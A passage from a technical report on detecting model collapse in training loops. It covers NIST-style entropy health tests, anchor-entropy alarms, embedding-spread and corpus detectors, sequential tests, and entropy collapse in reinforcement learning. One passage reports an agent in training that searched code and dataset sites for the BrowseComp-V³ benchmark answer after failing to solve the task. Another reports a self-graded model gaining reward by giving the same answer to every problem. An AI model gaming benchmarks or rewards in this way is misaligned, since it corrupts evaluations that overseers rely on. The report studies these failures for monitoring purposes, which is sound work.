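This example, made up for this report, applies NIST's tests directly to a training loop. A developer picks an open-ended prompt, such as a request to name a tree, samples many answers from the first model in the loop, and groups them by meaning. The most common answer makes up 25 per cent of the sample, so the min-entropy is 2 bits. For a 2-bit source and a false positive probability of 2⁻²⁰, NIST's cutoffs are 11 identical answers in a row for the Repetition Count Test and 177 matches in a window of 512 for the Adaptive Proportion Test. The developer applies both cutoffs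 to answers from every later generation.

The table shows how the Adaptive Proportion Test would respond as the most common answer gained ground.

| Share of the most common answer | Chance of an alarm in a window that starts with it | Average number of answers before an alarm |
|---|---|---|
| 25% | About one in a million | About 2 billion |
| 30% | 1.7% | About 100,000 |
| 36% | 78% | About 1,800 |
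| 50% | Almost 100% | Under 1,000 |

The Adaptive Proportion Test detects a doubling in an answer's share, to 50 per cent, almost at once. At 30 per cent, fewer than a third of windows start with that answer, so about 99.5 per cent of all windows pass. The Repetition Count Test is slower, needing about 4,100 answers on average to detect a share of 50 per cent and about 800,000 to detect one of 30 per cent.

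A small rise matters more in a training loop than in a chip because the next generation may increase it further. If each generation raised the share by a fifth, it would go from 25 to 30 to 36 per cent. The test would probably miss the rise to 30 per cent but detect the rise to 36. That would be a respectable result if the other conditions for a health test held.

Setting the baseline is the main difficulty, because training is supposed to change a model's answers. If the prompt had a correct answer, a rise in that answer's frequency from 25 to 90 per cent could mean that the model had learned it. An open-ended prompt only partly avoids this problem, because a model trained on forestry manuals should name different trees than it did before.

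The answers also provide less evidence about the loop than about the model that produced them. If each answer uses its own random draws, 512 answers describe that model quite accurately. But the loop produces only one model per generation, and a training run with a different random seed might have produced a different one. NIST deals with a similar problem by restarting a noise source 1,000 times, but few developers could afford to repeat a training run that many times.

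Finally, samples from a chip take almost no resources to produce, but a model has to generate a whole answer for each one. By Hill's rule of thumb, measuring this test's false alarm rate at α = 2⁻²⁰ takes about 5.4 billion samples. If each answer is 200 tokens long, that is over a trillion tokens. A developer who accepted more frequent false alarms would need far fewer answers.

### An alarm based on anchor entropy

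Developers can avoid depending on one prompt by measuring every version of a model on the same fixed set of inputs, called an anchor set. *Silent Collapse* (Zhang, 2026) used 2,000 anchor prompts and recorded the average entropy of the model's predictions on them.

The main experiment trained a small language model on TinyStories, a collection of simple children's stories produced by OpenAI's models, so "real" data here means original data, not human writing. Each generation produced stories to train the next. The synthetic share of the training data rose on a fixed schedule from 0 to 25, 50, 75 and finally 100 per cent in generation 4.

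Zhang's alarm goes off when anchor entropy falls below half its starting value. In ambiguous cases, Zhang also checked how far the model's internal representations of the anchor prompts moved between generations. This distance shrinks as a loop settles into a fixed pattern. Zhang counted a run as visibly collapsed when its perplexity on held-out stories rose above five times its lowest level so far and never recovered.

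In five runs, the median alarm came in generation 4 and the median collapse in generation 6. Zhang reports that the alarm came first in all five, with a median lead of two generations, but the quartiles suggest that at least one alarm came no earlier than its run's collapse. The upper quartile for the alarm was generation 6, which in a sample of five normally means that at least two alarms came in that generation or later. Both quartiles for collapse were also generation 6, so at most one run collapsed after that.

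The median alarm also came in the generation when the schedule removed the last of the original data. A developer who knew the schedule could have stopped the run then without measuring anything. Runs with different schedules, including some that never ran out of original data, would show whether the alarm adds information.

### Recovery after the alarm

An early alarm is more useful if delay makes the damage harder to repair. Zhang tested whether it does by taking four models from one unregulated run and training each on a mixture of synthetic stories and a little original data. The table gives each model's perplexity after this training, where lower is better.

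| Starting model | 0.5% original data, 400 steps | 2% original data, 800 steps | 10% original data, 1,600 steps |
|---|---|---|---|
| Generation 2 | 63.9 | 51.3 | 41.4 |
| Generation 4 | 57.3 | 45.2 | 36.9 |
| Generation 6 | 92.0 | 53.5 | 37.6 |
| Generation 8 | 123.9 | 61.3 | 38.8 |

With the smallest dose of original examples, the models from generations 6 and 8 ended up much worse than the earlier ones. The largest dose almost removed the difference, so late damage was repairable, but the repair required 80 times as many original examples if the batches were the same size.

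However, recovery did not become steadily harder. Generation 4 recovered better than generation 2 with every dose, although the median alarm came in generation 4. All four models stayed far above the perplexity of about 11 to 14 seen in Zhang's regulated runs. The synthetic stories that made up at least 90 per cent of the recovery data may have limited their recovery.

### Does the monitor help?

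Zhang also connected the alarm signal to a regulator, which reduces the synthetic share as anchor entropy falls. The regulator calculates a trust score by squaring the ratio of current to starting entropy, with a minimum of 0.2. For example, if entropy falls to 70 per cent of its starting level, the score is 0.49.

One of several simpler comparison methods used the trust scores in random order, which broke their connection with the model's current state. Two others kept the share of synthetic data constant.

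| Method | Average synthetic share | Final perplexity | Runs that collapsed |
|---|---|---|---|
| Original schedule | 89% | 189 million | All |
| Entropy regulator | 27% | 11.9 | None |
| Shuffled trust scores | 29% | 11.6 | None |
| Constant share | 50% | 13.7 | None |
| Constant share | 27% | 10.9 | None |

The shuffled scores worked about as well as the regulator on average, though their results varied more between runs. A constant share of 27 per cent did slightly better than either. The benefit therefore seems to have come from using less synthetic data, and the experiment gives no sign that measuring entropy helped.

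Zhang replies that nobody could have known the best constant share in advance, and that a regulator could adapt if data quality changed during a run. That is plausible, but the experiment did not include such a change. A developer who guessed 50 per cent would also have avoided collapse.

### The alarm on a second model

Zhang repeated the experiment with GPT-2, a language model with 124 million parameters, and text from Wikipedia. The published results provide a test of the alarm on data not used in the five-run result. The starting entropy was 3.48, so the alarm should sound below 1.74.

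| Generation | Entropy, original schedule | Perplexity, original schedule | Entropy, 10% real data | Perplexity, 10% real data |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 3.48 | 30.9 | 3.48 | 30.9 |
| 1 | 3.07 | 25.7 | 2.15 | 27.8 |
| 2 | 2.64 | 23.0 | **1.69** | 32.9 |
| 3 | 2.12 | 25.2 | **1.71** | 34.0 |
| 4 | **1.25** | 50.1 | 1.79 | 33.8 |
| 5 | **1.05** | 74.7 | 1.79 | 33.6 |
| 6 | **0.94** | 102.5 | 1.87 | 33.3 |
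| 7 | **0.87** | 130.0 | 1.98 | 31.9 |
| 10 | **0.78** | 208.0 | 2.21 | 29.7 |

Bold type marks the generations in which the alarm would sound. On the original schedule, it first sounds in generation 4, three generations before visible collapse, which by Zhang's definition comes in generation 7. But by generation 4 perplexity has already more than doubled from its minimum of 23.0, and anyone watching it would have noticed the rise.

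The run with 10 per cent real data triggers the alarm in generations 2 and 3 but never collapses. Its perplexity peaks at 34.0 and then falls below its starting level. The alarm comes earlier in this run than in the one that collapses. This run probably lost entropy faster at first because it went straight to 90 per cent synthetic data.

Requiring two low readings in a row, as OpenTitan's chip does, would not remove the false alarm. Requiring three would, but it would also delay the true alarm until generation 6, when perplexity had passed 100. A threshold of 40 per cent of the starting entropy would separate the two runs, but only someone who had already seen the results would know to choose it. No entropy threshold could have stopped the failing run by generation 3 without also stopping the surviving one.

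The results do support Zhang's broader point that a single perplexity reading can mislead. On the original schedule, perplexity was almost the same in generations 1 and 3, while entropy fell from 3.07 to 2.12. A developer who recorded perplexity at every generation could still tell these two apart, because perplexity was falling at one and rising at the other.

### Models trained on their own labels

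Zhang's image experiment started with 5,000 labelled photographs. The first classifier trained on the correct labels. From generation 2 onwards, each classifier trained only on labels produced by the one before. Over 25 generations, accuracy peaked early and then declined, and entropy fell before the decline became visible.

Part of that fall in entropy was intended. Zhang sharpened the labels at a temperature of 0.1, which turns a prediction of 60 per cent cat and 40 per cent dog into about 98 per cent cat. Training on such labels makes a classifier more certain whether or not the labels are right.

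In reinforcement learning, entropy can also rise rather than fall when training goes wrong. *Diagnosing and Stabilizing RLVR Training through Entropy Dynamics* found that entropy rose sharply as rewards collapsed.

### Measuring the text instead of the model

Anchor entropy requires access to the model's probabilities. *No Model Required* estimates entropy from the text alone. At each position in a document, the method finds the shortest phrase starting there that has not appeared earlier. In repetitive text these phrases are long, because the short ones have already occurred. For a document of n words with phrase lengths Λ₁, …, Λₙ, the estimate in bits per word is

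n log₂ n / (Λ₁ + … + Λₙ).

In the study's three loops, Llama-3.1-8B trained on its own documents for six generations. In each generation, the model wrote 80 documents, and 40 were passed on to the next. When the 40 were chosen at random, the last generation's text had an estimated 0.79 bits of entropy per word. When the 40 with the highest estimates were chosen, the figure was 1.43 bits, and the text contained 42 per cent more distinct three-word sequences. Choosing by the model's own entropy did not significantly improve the variety of words or phrases.

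The original model's entropy mostly reflected how familiar the topic was. It differed by up to 7 bits between topics but hardly at all between documents on the same topic. This matters for anchor sets too, because if a monitor's prompts changed between generations, a change of topic could look like a loss of variety.

The text-based estimate is also limited because it measures only repetition, so a document of random words would get a high score. The results show a useful filter and a measurable trend, but the study sets no alarm threshold and so gives no estimate of how often an alarm would be wrong.

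### The spread of embeddings

A model can repeat the same idea in different words, which a count of phrases would miss. *SIGMA* (Gu, Pang and colleagues, 2026) therefore measures variety with embeddings, which are lists of numbers that place texts with similar meanings close together. A fixed encoder turns each answer into a point in 384 dimensions. The SIGMA score is the logarithm of the product of the spreads in 384 perpendicular directions. Halving the spread in every direction would lower the score by 266.

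The logarithm makes the score sensitive to a loss of spread in a single direction. If the spread in one direction shrinks to a hundredth of its former value, the score falls by 4.6, even though the total spread may barely change. The method needs only the model's answers, so an outsider could apply it to a model they can query but not inspect.

The experiment ran for 50 generations with OPT-125m, the small model that Shumailov and colleagues used. Each generation wrote continuations of 1,000 passages of technical documentation, and the next generation trained only on those continuations. Training started from the original model each time in one setting and from the previous generation's weights in the other.

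| Generation | Change in score, restarting | Change in score, continuing |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | −51 | −51 |
| 5 | −139 | −127 |
| 6 | −135 | −156 |
| 7 | −145 | −277 |
| 11 | −172 | −656 |
| 16 | −169 | −266 |
| 20 | −136 | −1,223 |
| 50 | −151 | −1,537 |

At the end, the typical spread in each direction was about two-thirds of its original value in the first setting and about 2 per cent in the second. Carrying the weights forward did far more damage than synthetic data alone, although the two settings looked alike until about generation 6. The score recovered a good deal between generations 11 and 16 before falling again, so a developer relying on a short-term trend might have thought the danger had passed.

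Gu and colleagues treat a sustained fall as the sign of collapse, but do not set a threshold or measure false alarms. An alarm set at −200, a threshold chosen with hindsight, would never have gone off in the first setting but would have gone off from generation 7 onwards in the second. The first setting is still not a healthy control, because its model also trained only on synthetic text and the share of distinct word pairs fell from 73 to 33 per cent. Without a run on fresh real text, nobody can say how much of the initial drop of 51 comes from ordinary training.

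The calculated margin of error shrinks as the number of answers grows. It describes how accurately the score measures one model and doesn't include the variation between training runs.

A second, more cautious SIGMA score uses an upper limit on the spread that the measured sample could have missed. It ended at −142 in the first setting and −2 in the second, the opposite of what the damage would suggest. Gu and colleagues interpret a gap between the two scores as an early sign of collapse. However, the cautious score already differed between the settings in generation 1, at −43 and −1, even though both follow the same procedure in that generation. At least part of the gap seems more likely to come from a difference in how the researchers calculated the score.

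When training restarted each time, the score for creative prompts fell by 232, while the scores for the other four types fell by 51 to 81. The groups contained different numbers of prompts, so these drops are not strictly comparable, but open-ended requests may reveal lost variety sooner than factual ones. This could help developers choose anchor prompts.

### Testing a corpus before training

All the monitors so far examine a model or its output after training. Testing the data before the model sees it would be closer to testing raw noise. *SynthSentry* (Myakala, Namburi and colleagues, 2026) proposes a test for a corpus of unrecorded origin.

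SynthSentry measures the variety of words, how quickly rare word sequences thin out, and how much three small language models' predictability scores for the text differ. The scores tend to differ less for machine-written text. The test then calculates how far these measurements are from those of reference text written before generative AI became common, allowing for correlations between the measurements. The developer chooses a false-alarm rate, and repeated samples of other clean text are used to set the threshold.

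Calibrating on separate documents greatly reduced false alarms. When Myakala and colleagues took a 5 per cent threshold directly from the 15 documents used to fit the reference, the test flagged 21 per cent of clean encyclopedic, legal and clinical documents. With a separate set of 100 documents for calibration, false alarms fell to between 4 and 7 per cent in all six subject areas. Each figure is based on 90 test results, and all the documents except the source code came from templates, so real contracts or medical notes might give different results.

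The researchers measured detection by AUROC, the probability that a randomly chosen synthetic document scores higher than a randomly chosen clean one. An AUROC of 0.5 is no better than chance.

| Source of synthetic text | AUROC | AUROC with related models removed from the panel |
|---|---|---|
| distilgpt2 | 0.81 | 0.82 |
| pythia-70m | 0.97 | 0.89 |
| opt-125m | 0.93 | 0.96 |
| SmolLM2-135M-Instruct | 0.93 | 0.93 |

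These results come from 12 clean and 12 synthetic documents per model. Changing the random seed moved the results by 0.05 to 0.15, and the differences in the table are no larger than that. AUROC averages over every possible threshold, so it does not measure how much synthetic text the 5 per cent threshold would catch. All four models are tiny by current standards, and a frontier model's prose may be much harder to detect.

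Myakala and colleagues planned to test text from several generations of a training loop but did not run that experiment, so their results concern synthetic text in general. In a separate test that ranked corpora by their share of synthetic text, word variety alone (correlation 0.97) did better than the combined score (0.93). The synthetic text in that test consisted of repetitive templates, which made it unusually easy to detect by word variety.

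Even a perfect detector of synthetic text would not test grounding, since it would flag model-written programs that had passed an outside check and accept a human essay full of invented facts. Good records of each document's origin and the checks it passed are more direct evidence of grounding, so SynthSentry is most useful when those records are missing.

### The cost of a false alarm

A false alarm from SynthSentry may waste only a batch of text, but removing text can still do harm. In one small trial where synthetic material had done no measurable harm, removing the 75 per cent of batches with the highest scores deleted two or three of the eight facts the model was supposed to learn. An alarm that stops a training run can waste far more, because expensive hardware sits idle while people investigate.

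The share of alarms that are genuine also depends on how often runs fail. In another made-up example, suppose a monitor detects 90 per cent of failing runs and wrongly stops 5 per cent of healthy ones. Two-thirds of its alarms are genuine if one run in ten fails, but only about 15 per cent are if one in a hundred fails. At that lower failure rate, engineers may soon start to ignore the alarms.

The usual remedy is to respond to weaker evidence with less disruptive actions. Xie and Hu suggest green, amber and red thresholds for several measures, including the variety of text and coverage of rare material. An amber reading puts the run into a guarded mode, while a red one starts a four-step plan in which developers lower the synthetic share, sample more varied text, add real data, and then return to the last stable version. NIST similarly allows different responses to intermittent and persistent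 failures. Xie and Hu do not give error rates for their thresholds.

The second step could also stop the alarm without repairing the loop. Raising the temperature immediately makes text more varied, so the monitor's readings might return to normal before any new facts entered the loop. A developer could prevent this by keeping the sampling settings for the anchor set constant and changing only those used to generate training data.

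Monitors should be compared at the same false-alarm rate, since any monitor can detect more failures by raising more alarms. Mullett (2026), in *Benchmarking Recursive-Collapse Warning Claims Under Matched False-Positive Control*, required every detector to raise an alarm in 3 to 7 per cent of healthy cases. None of the detectors met this condition on data from financial markets or a simulated film recommender. On the recommender, the closest of 105 settings to this range raised an alarm in 1.4 per cent of healthy cases and 11 per cent of failures. Having too few false alarms is hardly a fault, so the problem with this setting is its low detection rate. Mullett's own detector never raised an alarm on its planned setting.

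For language models, Mullett checked only that perplexity figures read from Shumailov and colleagues' charts moved in the expected direction. No one has yet run the equal-false-alarm test on a training loop.

### Tests that can run continuously

Checking a run repeatedly raises the risk of a false alarm. If each of 20 independent checks has a 5 per cent risk of a false alarm, a healthy run has a 64 per cent chance of triggering at least one. Farran (2026) points out in *When Your Model Stops Working* that an ordinary test repeated indefinitely will eventually raise an alarm even if the model is perfectly stable.

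Sequential tests avoid this by limiting the risk over the whole run. One kind, called an e-process, works like a series of bets against the claim that nothing has changed. In the tree example, a gambler starts with a stake of 1 and bets that the most common answer has risen from 25 to 30 per cent. The stake is multiplied by 0.30/0.25 = 1.2 whenever that answer appears and by 0.70/0.75 ≈ 0.93 whenever another does. If the share is still 25 per cent, the bets are fair:

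0.25 × 1.2 + 0.75 × 0.93 ≈ 1.

With fair bets, the chance that the gambler's stake ever reaches K is at most 1/K. Setting the alarm at K = 2²⁰ therefore limits the chance of a false alarm over the whole run to about one in a million.

If the share has risen to 30 per cent, the bets raise the alarm after about 2,200 answers on average. The Adaptive Proportion Test needs about 100,000, although its limit applies to each window rather than to the whole run. At a share of 50 per cent, the bets raise the alarm after about 250 answers. The stake shrinks while nothing is wrong, which would delay detection of a later change, so practical versions keep adding small new stakes.

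*Who Drifted* (2026) tests this approach on AI judges, models that grade other models' work, using a stream of fixed anchor items. A common method that compares recent results with earlier ones raised false alarms in 75 per cent of stable streams on one dataset and 67 per cent on another. The e-process raised false alarms in 3 per cent, and detected the various kinds of drift in 83 to 100 per cent of cases.

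A different approach sets the average time between false alarms. This suits a chip that operates for years but can mislead in a short training run. As *A complete characterization of sequential testability and change detectability in i.i.d. models* (2026) explains, an average allows false alarms to cluster near the start. A monitor that stopped half of all healthy runs in generation 1 and the other half in generation 1,999 would have an average of 1,000 generations. For a run of 20 generations, developers need to know the probability that the monitor will ever stop a healthy run.

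Even with better statistics, a developer still has to choose a suitable baseline. If the baseline is the first model's answers, a sequential test will quickly detect the changes that training was supposed to produce. *Optimal distribution-free sequential change detection with conformal martingales* (2026) notes that a test of one feature can miss changes in others. The share of people naming an oak could stay constant while the model's knowledge of trees became less accurate.

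A more useful baseline would be how much entropy changes in comparable healthy training. A developer could train 19 models on fresh real data, record the lowest anchor entropy each reached, and stop a new run only if its anchor entropy fell below all 19 values. If the new run were also healthy and otherwise comparable, each of the 20 runs would be equally likely to have the lowest value, so the risk of a false alarm would be one in 20. Reducing the risk to one in 100 would take 99 healthy runs.

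Repeating a training run 19 times is affordable for a model the size of GPT-2. A company training its largest model could not do this, and would have to assume that a threshold found on small models still applied. Zhang and Gu and colleagues tested their monitors on models with about 125 million parameters, so their results cannot show whether a threshold found at that size would apply to much larger models.

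## Tests for reinforcement learning loops

A loop that trains a model on its own text produces one new model per generation, so its monitor gets few readings. In reinforcement learning, developers can take a reading after every update, and many already log two useful measures, the reward and the model's entropy. A change in either measure can mean different things depending on whether the reward comes from an outside checker or from the model itself.

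### Policy entropy and why it falls

Reinforcement learning researchers call the model a policy, because it chooses actions, and each token it writes counts as one action. Policy entropy, H, is the average, over all positions t in the sampled answers, of the Shannon entropy

Hₜ = −Σ pₜ(v) ln pₜ(v).

Here pₜ(v) is the probability that the next token is v. Researchers usually use the natural logarithm, so the unit is the nat, which is about 1.44 bits.

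A hypothetical example with two tokens shows why training lowers entropy. Suppose the model chooses token X with probability 0.8 and token Y with probability 0.2, which gives an entropy of 0.50 nats. X always leads to a correct answer and earns a reward of 1, while Y leads to a wrong answer and earns 0, so the average reward is 0.8. Each token's advantage is its reward minus that average, which is +0.2 for X and −0.8 for Y.

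The model computes the probabilities from raw scores called logits, one for each token. A basic training step changes each logit by the token's probability times its advantage times a step size. With a step size of 1, X's logit rises by 0.16 and Y's falls by 0.16. The probability of X rises to 0.85, and the entropy drops to 0.43 nats.

If Y were the successful token, the same step would cut X's probability to 0.74 and raise the entropy to 0.57. Entropy would keep rising until the two tokens were equally likely, then fall as Y became more likely than X. The model ends up nearly certain in both cases, but entropy falls from the start only if the model already preferred the successful token.

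In *The Entropy Mechanism of Reinforcement Learning for Reasoning Language Models*, Cui, Zhang and colleagues (2025) use a simplified model to derive the general rule that entropy falls when likely tokens tend to have high advantages. Likely tokens did tend to have high advantages throughout their training run with Qwen2.5-7B. A few tokens contributed far more than the rest to the covariance between log-probability and advantage. In the first step, the top 0.02 per cent had an average contribution of 5.65, compared with 0.003 for all tokens.

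### A formula linking entropy to accuracy

Cui and colleagues trained 11 models with between 0.5 and 32 billion parameters on maths and coding problems with checkable answers. On average, 73 per cent of the fall in entropy and 76 per cent of the gain in accuracy came in the first 200 of 2,400 updates. Test accuracy R followed a simple curve:

R = −a exp(H) + b,

where a and b depend on the model and the training data. The term exp(H) can be read as the number of equally likely tokens that would give the same entropy. It is 2 for an even choice between two tokens and 1 for complete certainty. With made-up values of a = 0.3 and b = 0.9, accuracy would be 30 per cent when exp(H) is 2 and 57 per cent when H is 0.1. It could never pass 60 per cent, because exp(H) cannot go below 1.

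For the Qwen2.5 models, Cui and colleagues fitted the curve to the first 36 training steps and predicted accuracy over the next 200 with a typical error of about 1 percentage point.

Such a curve could supply the baseline that most training loops lack. Where a noise source is checked against one assessed entropy, a training run would be checked against the accuracy expected at its current level of entropy, and an alarm could sound if accuracy fell well below that. This would work only if the curve applied to the run, and Cui and colleagues limit it to runs in which developers do nothing to control entropy. They warn that other models and kinds of training data have shown different patterns.

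The relation can break, as it did with KL-Cov, a method from the same paper that restrains the update on the small share of tokens with the highest covariance. KL-Cov kept entropy more than ten times as high as ordinary training did, and raised the average score of Qwen2.5-32B on seven maths tests from 45.8 to 52.2. The original curve predicts lower accuracy at higher entropy.

Jin and colleagues later tested the link between entropy and accuracy more widely. The table shows their coding and instruction-following results, described earlier, along with results for five maths tests and a second measure of success. If accuracy always rose as entropy fell, every correlation in the first column of figures would be −1.

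| Test | Correlation of entropy with average accuracy | Correlation with success in at least one of 64 attempts |
|---|---|---|
| AIME 2024 (maths) | 0.42 | 0.13 |
| AIME 2025 (maths) | 0.05 | 0.25 |
| MATH500 (maths) | 0.09 | 0.46 |
| AMC 2023 (maths) | −0.13 | 0.59 |
| Minerva (maths) | −0.15 | 0.57 |
| LiveCodeBench (coding) | −0.89 | −0.19 |
| IF-Eval (following instructions) | 0.63 | −0.32 |

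Only the coding test has a correlation close to −1. On the maths tests, which most resemble the training problems, average accuracy is only weakly correlated with entropy, and on AIME 2024 the correlation has the opposite sign. The second column shows that higher entropy went with a better chance of at least one success on all five maths tests, probably because more varied attempts cover more methods. A developer who cares about the best of many attempts would therefore set a different alarm from one who cares about the average.

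Ordinary training settings can reverse the trend in entropy. Training software usually limits how much one update can change a token's probability. When Jin and colleagues raised the upper limit from 0.2 to 0.28, entropy stopped falling and even rose. Making four updates instead of one from each batch of answers sped up whichever trend was under way. The problems and answer checks stayed the same, so a threshold tuned under one setting could fail under another.

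The same experiments suggest a more informative measurement, the gap between the probabilities a model gives to its correct answers and to its wrong ones. Before training, the model gave noticeably higher probabilities to its correct answers. Training raised both probabilities and narrowed the gap, and runs that lost more entropy became more overconfident. A developer could track the gap directly using some questions with known answers.

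### Collapse and explosion in logged runs

*Practical Lessons from Reinforcement Learning Post-Training* (Verma, 2026) describes five versions of a small agent that answers questions by querying a search engine. In the first version, entropy fell from 0.188 to 0.070 over 250 steps and learning stalled. The software did not crash, and Verma warns that the reward in such a run can look flat but acceptable.

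This kind of training compares several attempts at the same question and makes those that beat the group's average reward more likely. Learning stalls when all the attempts are nearly identical, because they earn the same reward and none has an advantage, so the task reward provides no learning signal. For example, if eight independent attempts each have a 50 per cent chance of success, all eight get the same result in fewer than 1 per cent of groups. With a 95 per cent chance of success, the share rises to 66 per cent.

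The share of groups with identical rewards is a more direct measure than entropy of how much the model can still learn from its current problems. Many training programs discard these groups automatically, so developers have to count them first.

The obvious remedy for low entropy is a bonus that rewards it. Verma tried this in the second and third versions and found no stable setting. A small bonus did not stop the collapse. A large one caused the opposite failure, in which entropy grew until the model wrote incoherent text and stopped improving. Cui and colleagues found how narrow the range can be:

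| Weight of the entropy bonus | Result |
|---|---|
| 0.0001 and 0.001 | Little effect on entropy |
| 0.005 | Stable entropy, but no better accuracy than other methods |
| 0.01 | Entropy explosion |

A noise source cannot have too much entropy, so NIST's tests check only for signs of entropy loss. A training monitor also needs an upper limit on entropy.

He, Liu and colleagues (2025) also found in *Skywork Open Reasoner 1 Technical Report* that the effect of an entropy bonus depended heavily on its weight and on the training data. They replaced the fixed weight with one that increases when entropy is below a target and decreases when it is above. Test scores improved steadily with this method. In their other comparisons, faster entropy collapse generally went with worse scores. Larger batches made little difference, but reusing each batch for several updates sped up the collapse.

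When software automatically adjusts the entropy bonus to hold entropy steady, the entropy reading becomes less useful as an alarm because the adjustment can hide a problem. The size of the bonus might be a better signal. If the software had to keep increasing it to hold the same entropy, training would be pushing increasingly hard towards certainty.

Verma's fifth version used Clip-Cov, another method from Cui and colleagues, which leaves a few high-covariance tokens out of each update. Entropy fluctuated, settled near 0.73, and then drifted down to about 0.64 by step 750. The first version had started at 0.188, so even successive versions of one agent had no single healthy entropy value.

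Verma suggests that the slow decline helped, because accuracy on two sets of questions rose by 8.4 and 5.6 percentage points between steps 500 and 750. Each set had only about 36 questions, so the gains amount to about three and two questions, respectively. Verma calculates a margin of error of plus or minus 16 points for sets of that size.

Other runs in the book also suggest that entropy alone is not a reliable signal. Low entropy accompanied useful learning in one group of runs, while in another entropy stayed high as accuracy fluctuated. In four later failures, the number of search turns the agent took was a better early warning, changing about 15 steps before the score did.

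### An alarm with two conditions

*Long-MDR* (Tang, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) comes closest to a health test with a planned response. The team trained a 9-billion-parameter agent to answer questions about images by searching the web, with up to 75 tool-using turns per question. A separate model scores each final answer from 0 to 1 against a known correct one, so the loop has external grounding.

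Their alarm does not treat every fall in entropy as a fault. It compares moving averages of entropy and score with their values w updates earlier, and requires both of these conditions to hold for several checks in a row:

entropy before − entropy now ≥ δ_H

|score now − score before| ≤ δ_a.

Suppose, for illustration, that the limits are δ_H = 0.1 and δ_a = 0.01. A run whose entropy fell from 0.50 to 0.35 while its score moved from 0.400 to 0.405 would meet both conditions. If the score had risen to 0.450 instead, the alarm would not trigger, because the model would be gaining accuracy as it became more certain.

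The rule uses the raw correctness score. The training reward also includes adjustments of 0.1 for behaviour such as repeating a search, so it can rise even when the answers don't improve.

After the alarm, Tang and colleagues restored the model's weights and the optimiser's state (the record of recent updates that shapes the next ones) from the checkpoint at step 20, before the collapse. They set the weight of the entropy bonus to 0.005 and cut the learning rate from 2 × 10⁻⁶ to 1.5 × 10⁻⁶. Entropy eventually recovered, and the score started to improve again. By step 25 the agent answered 42.3 per cent of questions correctly on BrowseComp-V³, a web-browsing test, which was more than the original run reached when it continued from step 20.

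That result used a limit of 75 turns. With a limit of 50, Tang and colleagues report 35.7 per cent, so scores are comparable only at the same limit.

The response took much less time than restarting would have. From step 6 onwards, generating the agent's attempts took an average of 25 minutes per step, so repeating five steps added about two hours, plus the time for the updates. An alarm that came 50 steps late would have wasted most of a day.

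The only evidence for the alarm is one rescue in one run, which is too little to estimate a false alarm rate. The description of the rule also omits the values for the window, the limits and the number of consecutive checks. The experiment cannot separate the effect of the larger bonus from that of the lower learning rate, and since only one run continued with each group of settings, part of the difference could be chance.

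The rule also ignores rising entropy, and it could miss a fall slow enough to stay under δ_H in every window. It would even miss a run in which entropy and accuracy fell together, because the second condition requires the score to stay nearly constant. Developers could fix this last gap by requiring only that the score has not risen by more than δ_a.

A model that had learned all it could from its problems would also trigger the alarm, since its entropy could fall while its score stayed at the maximum. If the score improves after the rollback and change of settings, the original run was stuck. If it does not, the developer has lost a few hours.

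Even a grounded score does not show how the agent found its answer. Tang and colleagues published a record of one attempt from step 16 of training, in which the agent had to say how many red life rings hung on a railing in a photograph. After about 30 unsuccessful searches, it looked up the BrowseComp-V³ test by name and visited pages on two sites that host code and datasets, stating that it aimed to retrieve the answer. Its final answer was correct. Neither condition of the alarm could flag such an attempt.

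### When the model grades itself

In a loop with an outside checker, entropy collapse mostly wastes computing time, because the checker still rejects wrong answers. If the model supplies its own reward, training can make the model worse while every internal metric improves.

In *Can Large Reasoning Models Self-Train?*, Shafayat, Tajwar and colleagues (2025) trained Qwen2.5-Math-7B without correct answers, rewarding it for matching the majority answer among 32 solutions to each problem. When the model trained on about 17,000 maths problems, its accuracy on separate tests at first rose as quickly as in training with known answers. Accuracy peaked after 400 to 600 steps, at about three-quarters of the level that training with known answers eventually reached, and then collapsed.

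The model's reward jumped at about the time its accuracy collapsed. This reward measures only agreement, so a model that gives the same answer to every problem earns the maximum. When the researchers read the outputs, they found nearly random text followed by the same final answer, almost regardless of the question.

Neither an alarm for low entropy nor Tang and colleagues' rule would have caught this failure, because random text has high entropy. If developers had also given that rule the model's own reward instead of a checked score, the sudden jump would have looked like progress.

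Yet the same kind of reward drove entropy down in the experiment by Bingxiang He and colleagues described earlier. Their larger comparison shows that the symptoms depend on the reward's formula. Majority voting made the model worse only gradually. A reward equal to the probability of the whole answer made answers too short, because that probability is the product of the probabilities of all the tokens. If each token has probability 0.99, a 100-token answer gets a reward of 0.37 and a 10-token answer gets 0.90.

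Entropy is even less informative when a model is rewarded for low entropy, as in *Maximizing Confidence Alone Improves Reasoning* (2025), because entropy is then the reward with its sign flipped.

Shafayat and colleagues found two ways to postpone or avoid the collapse. Training on the easiest third of the problems kept the run stable through three passes over the data. Using fixed labels, all taken from the original model's majority votes before training began, gave accuracy comparable to that of the self-updating version and made training much more stable. The model in training cannot shift the fixed labels towards a single answer, although they contain no more outside information than the changing ones.

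The better a model's confidence matches its correctness, the longer it tends to train on its own judgement before collapsing. Bingxiang He and colleagues therefore propose using the number of steps before collapse to quickly predict how much the model would gain from training with real answers.

### Signals that reveal a failing self-graded loop

The table shows how several signals behaved in Shafayat and colleagues' run on the large collection.

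| Signal | At or after the collapse | Does it require known answers? |
|---|---|---|
| Model's own reward | Jumped | No |
| Entropy of the text | Very high | No |
| Distance from the starting model | Jumped | No |
| Variety of final answers across problems | Almost none | No |
| Accuracy on held-out problems | Fell sharply | Yes |

The distance in the third row is the KL divergence, which measures how far the model's next-token probabilities have moved from those of the original model. It rose sharply when accuracy began to fall. But successful training also increases this distance, and Shafayat and colleagues did not set a threshold or count false alarms.

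The fourth row suggests a use for NIST's tests that is this report's own and not drawn from these studies. Suppose a developer records one final answer to each of a series of different problems, and the most common correct answer applies to one problem in 16. The min-entropy is then 4 bits. At a false positive probability of 2⁻²⁰, the Adaptive Proportion Test raises an alarm at 62 matches in a window of 512 answers. At the same probability, the Repetition Count Test raises one after six identical answers in a row, so it would quickly catch a model that gives every problem the same answer.

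This test largely avoids a moving baseline. The mix of correct answers depends on the problems, so if the problems arrive in random order, the mix stays constant while the model learns. However, the test can catch only the last stage of the failure. A model that gives wrong but varied answers would pass, as would one that declines gradually in the way Bingxiang He and colleagues observed.

Known answers can reveal the decline much earlier. Shafayat and colleagues held back 1 per cent of their problems, about 174, and used the correct answers only to monitor accuracy. Accuracy on this set peaked at nearly the same step as on the other tests, so stopping there kept almost all of the gains. Bingxiang He and colleagues also used known answers to check how often the model's own reward matched the true one. The two matched less often as the reward rose, which showed that the model was gaining agreement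 while losing correctness.

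## Tests for agents that learn from their own records

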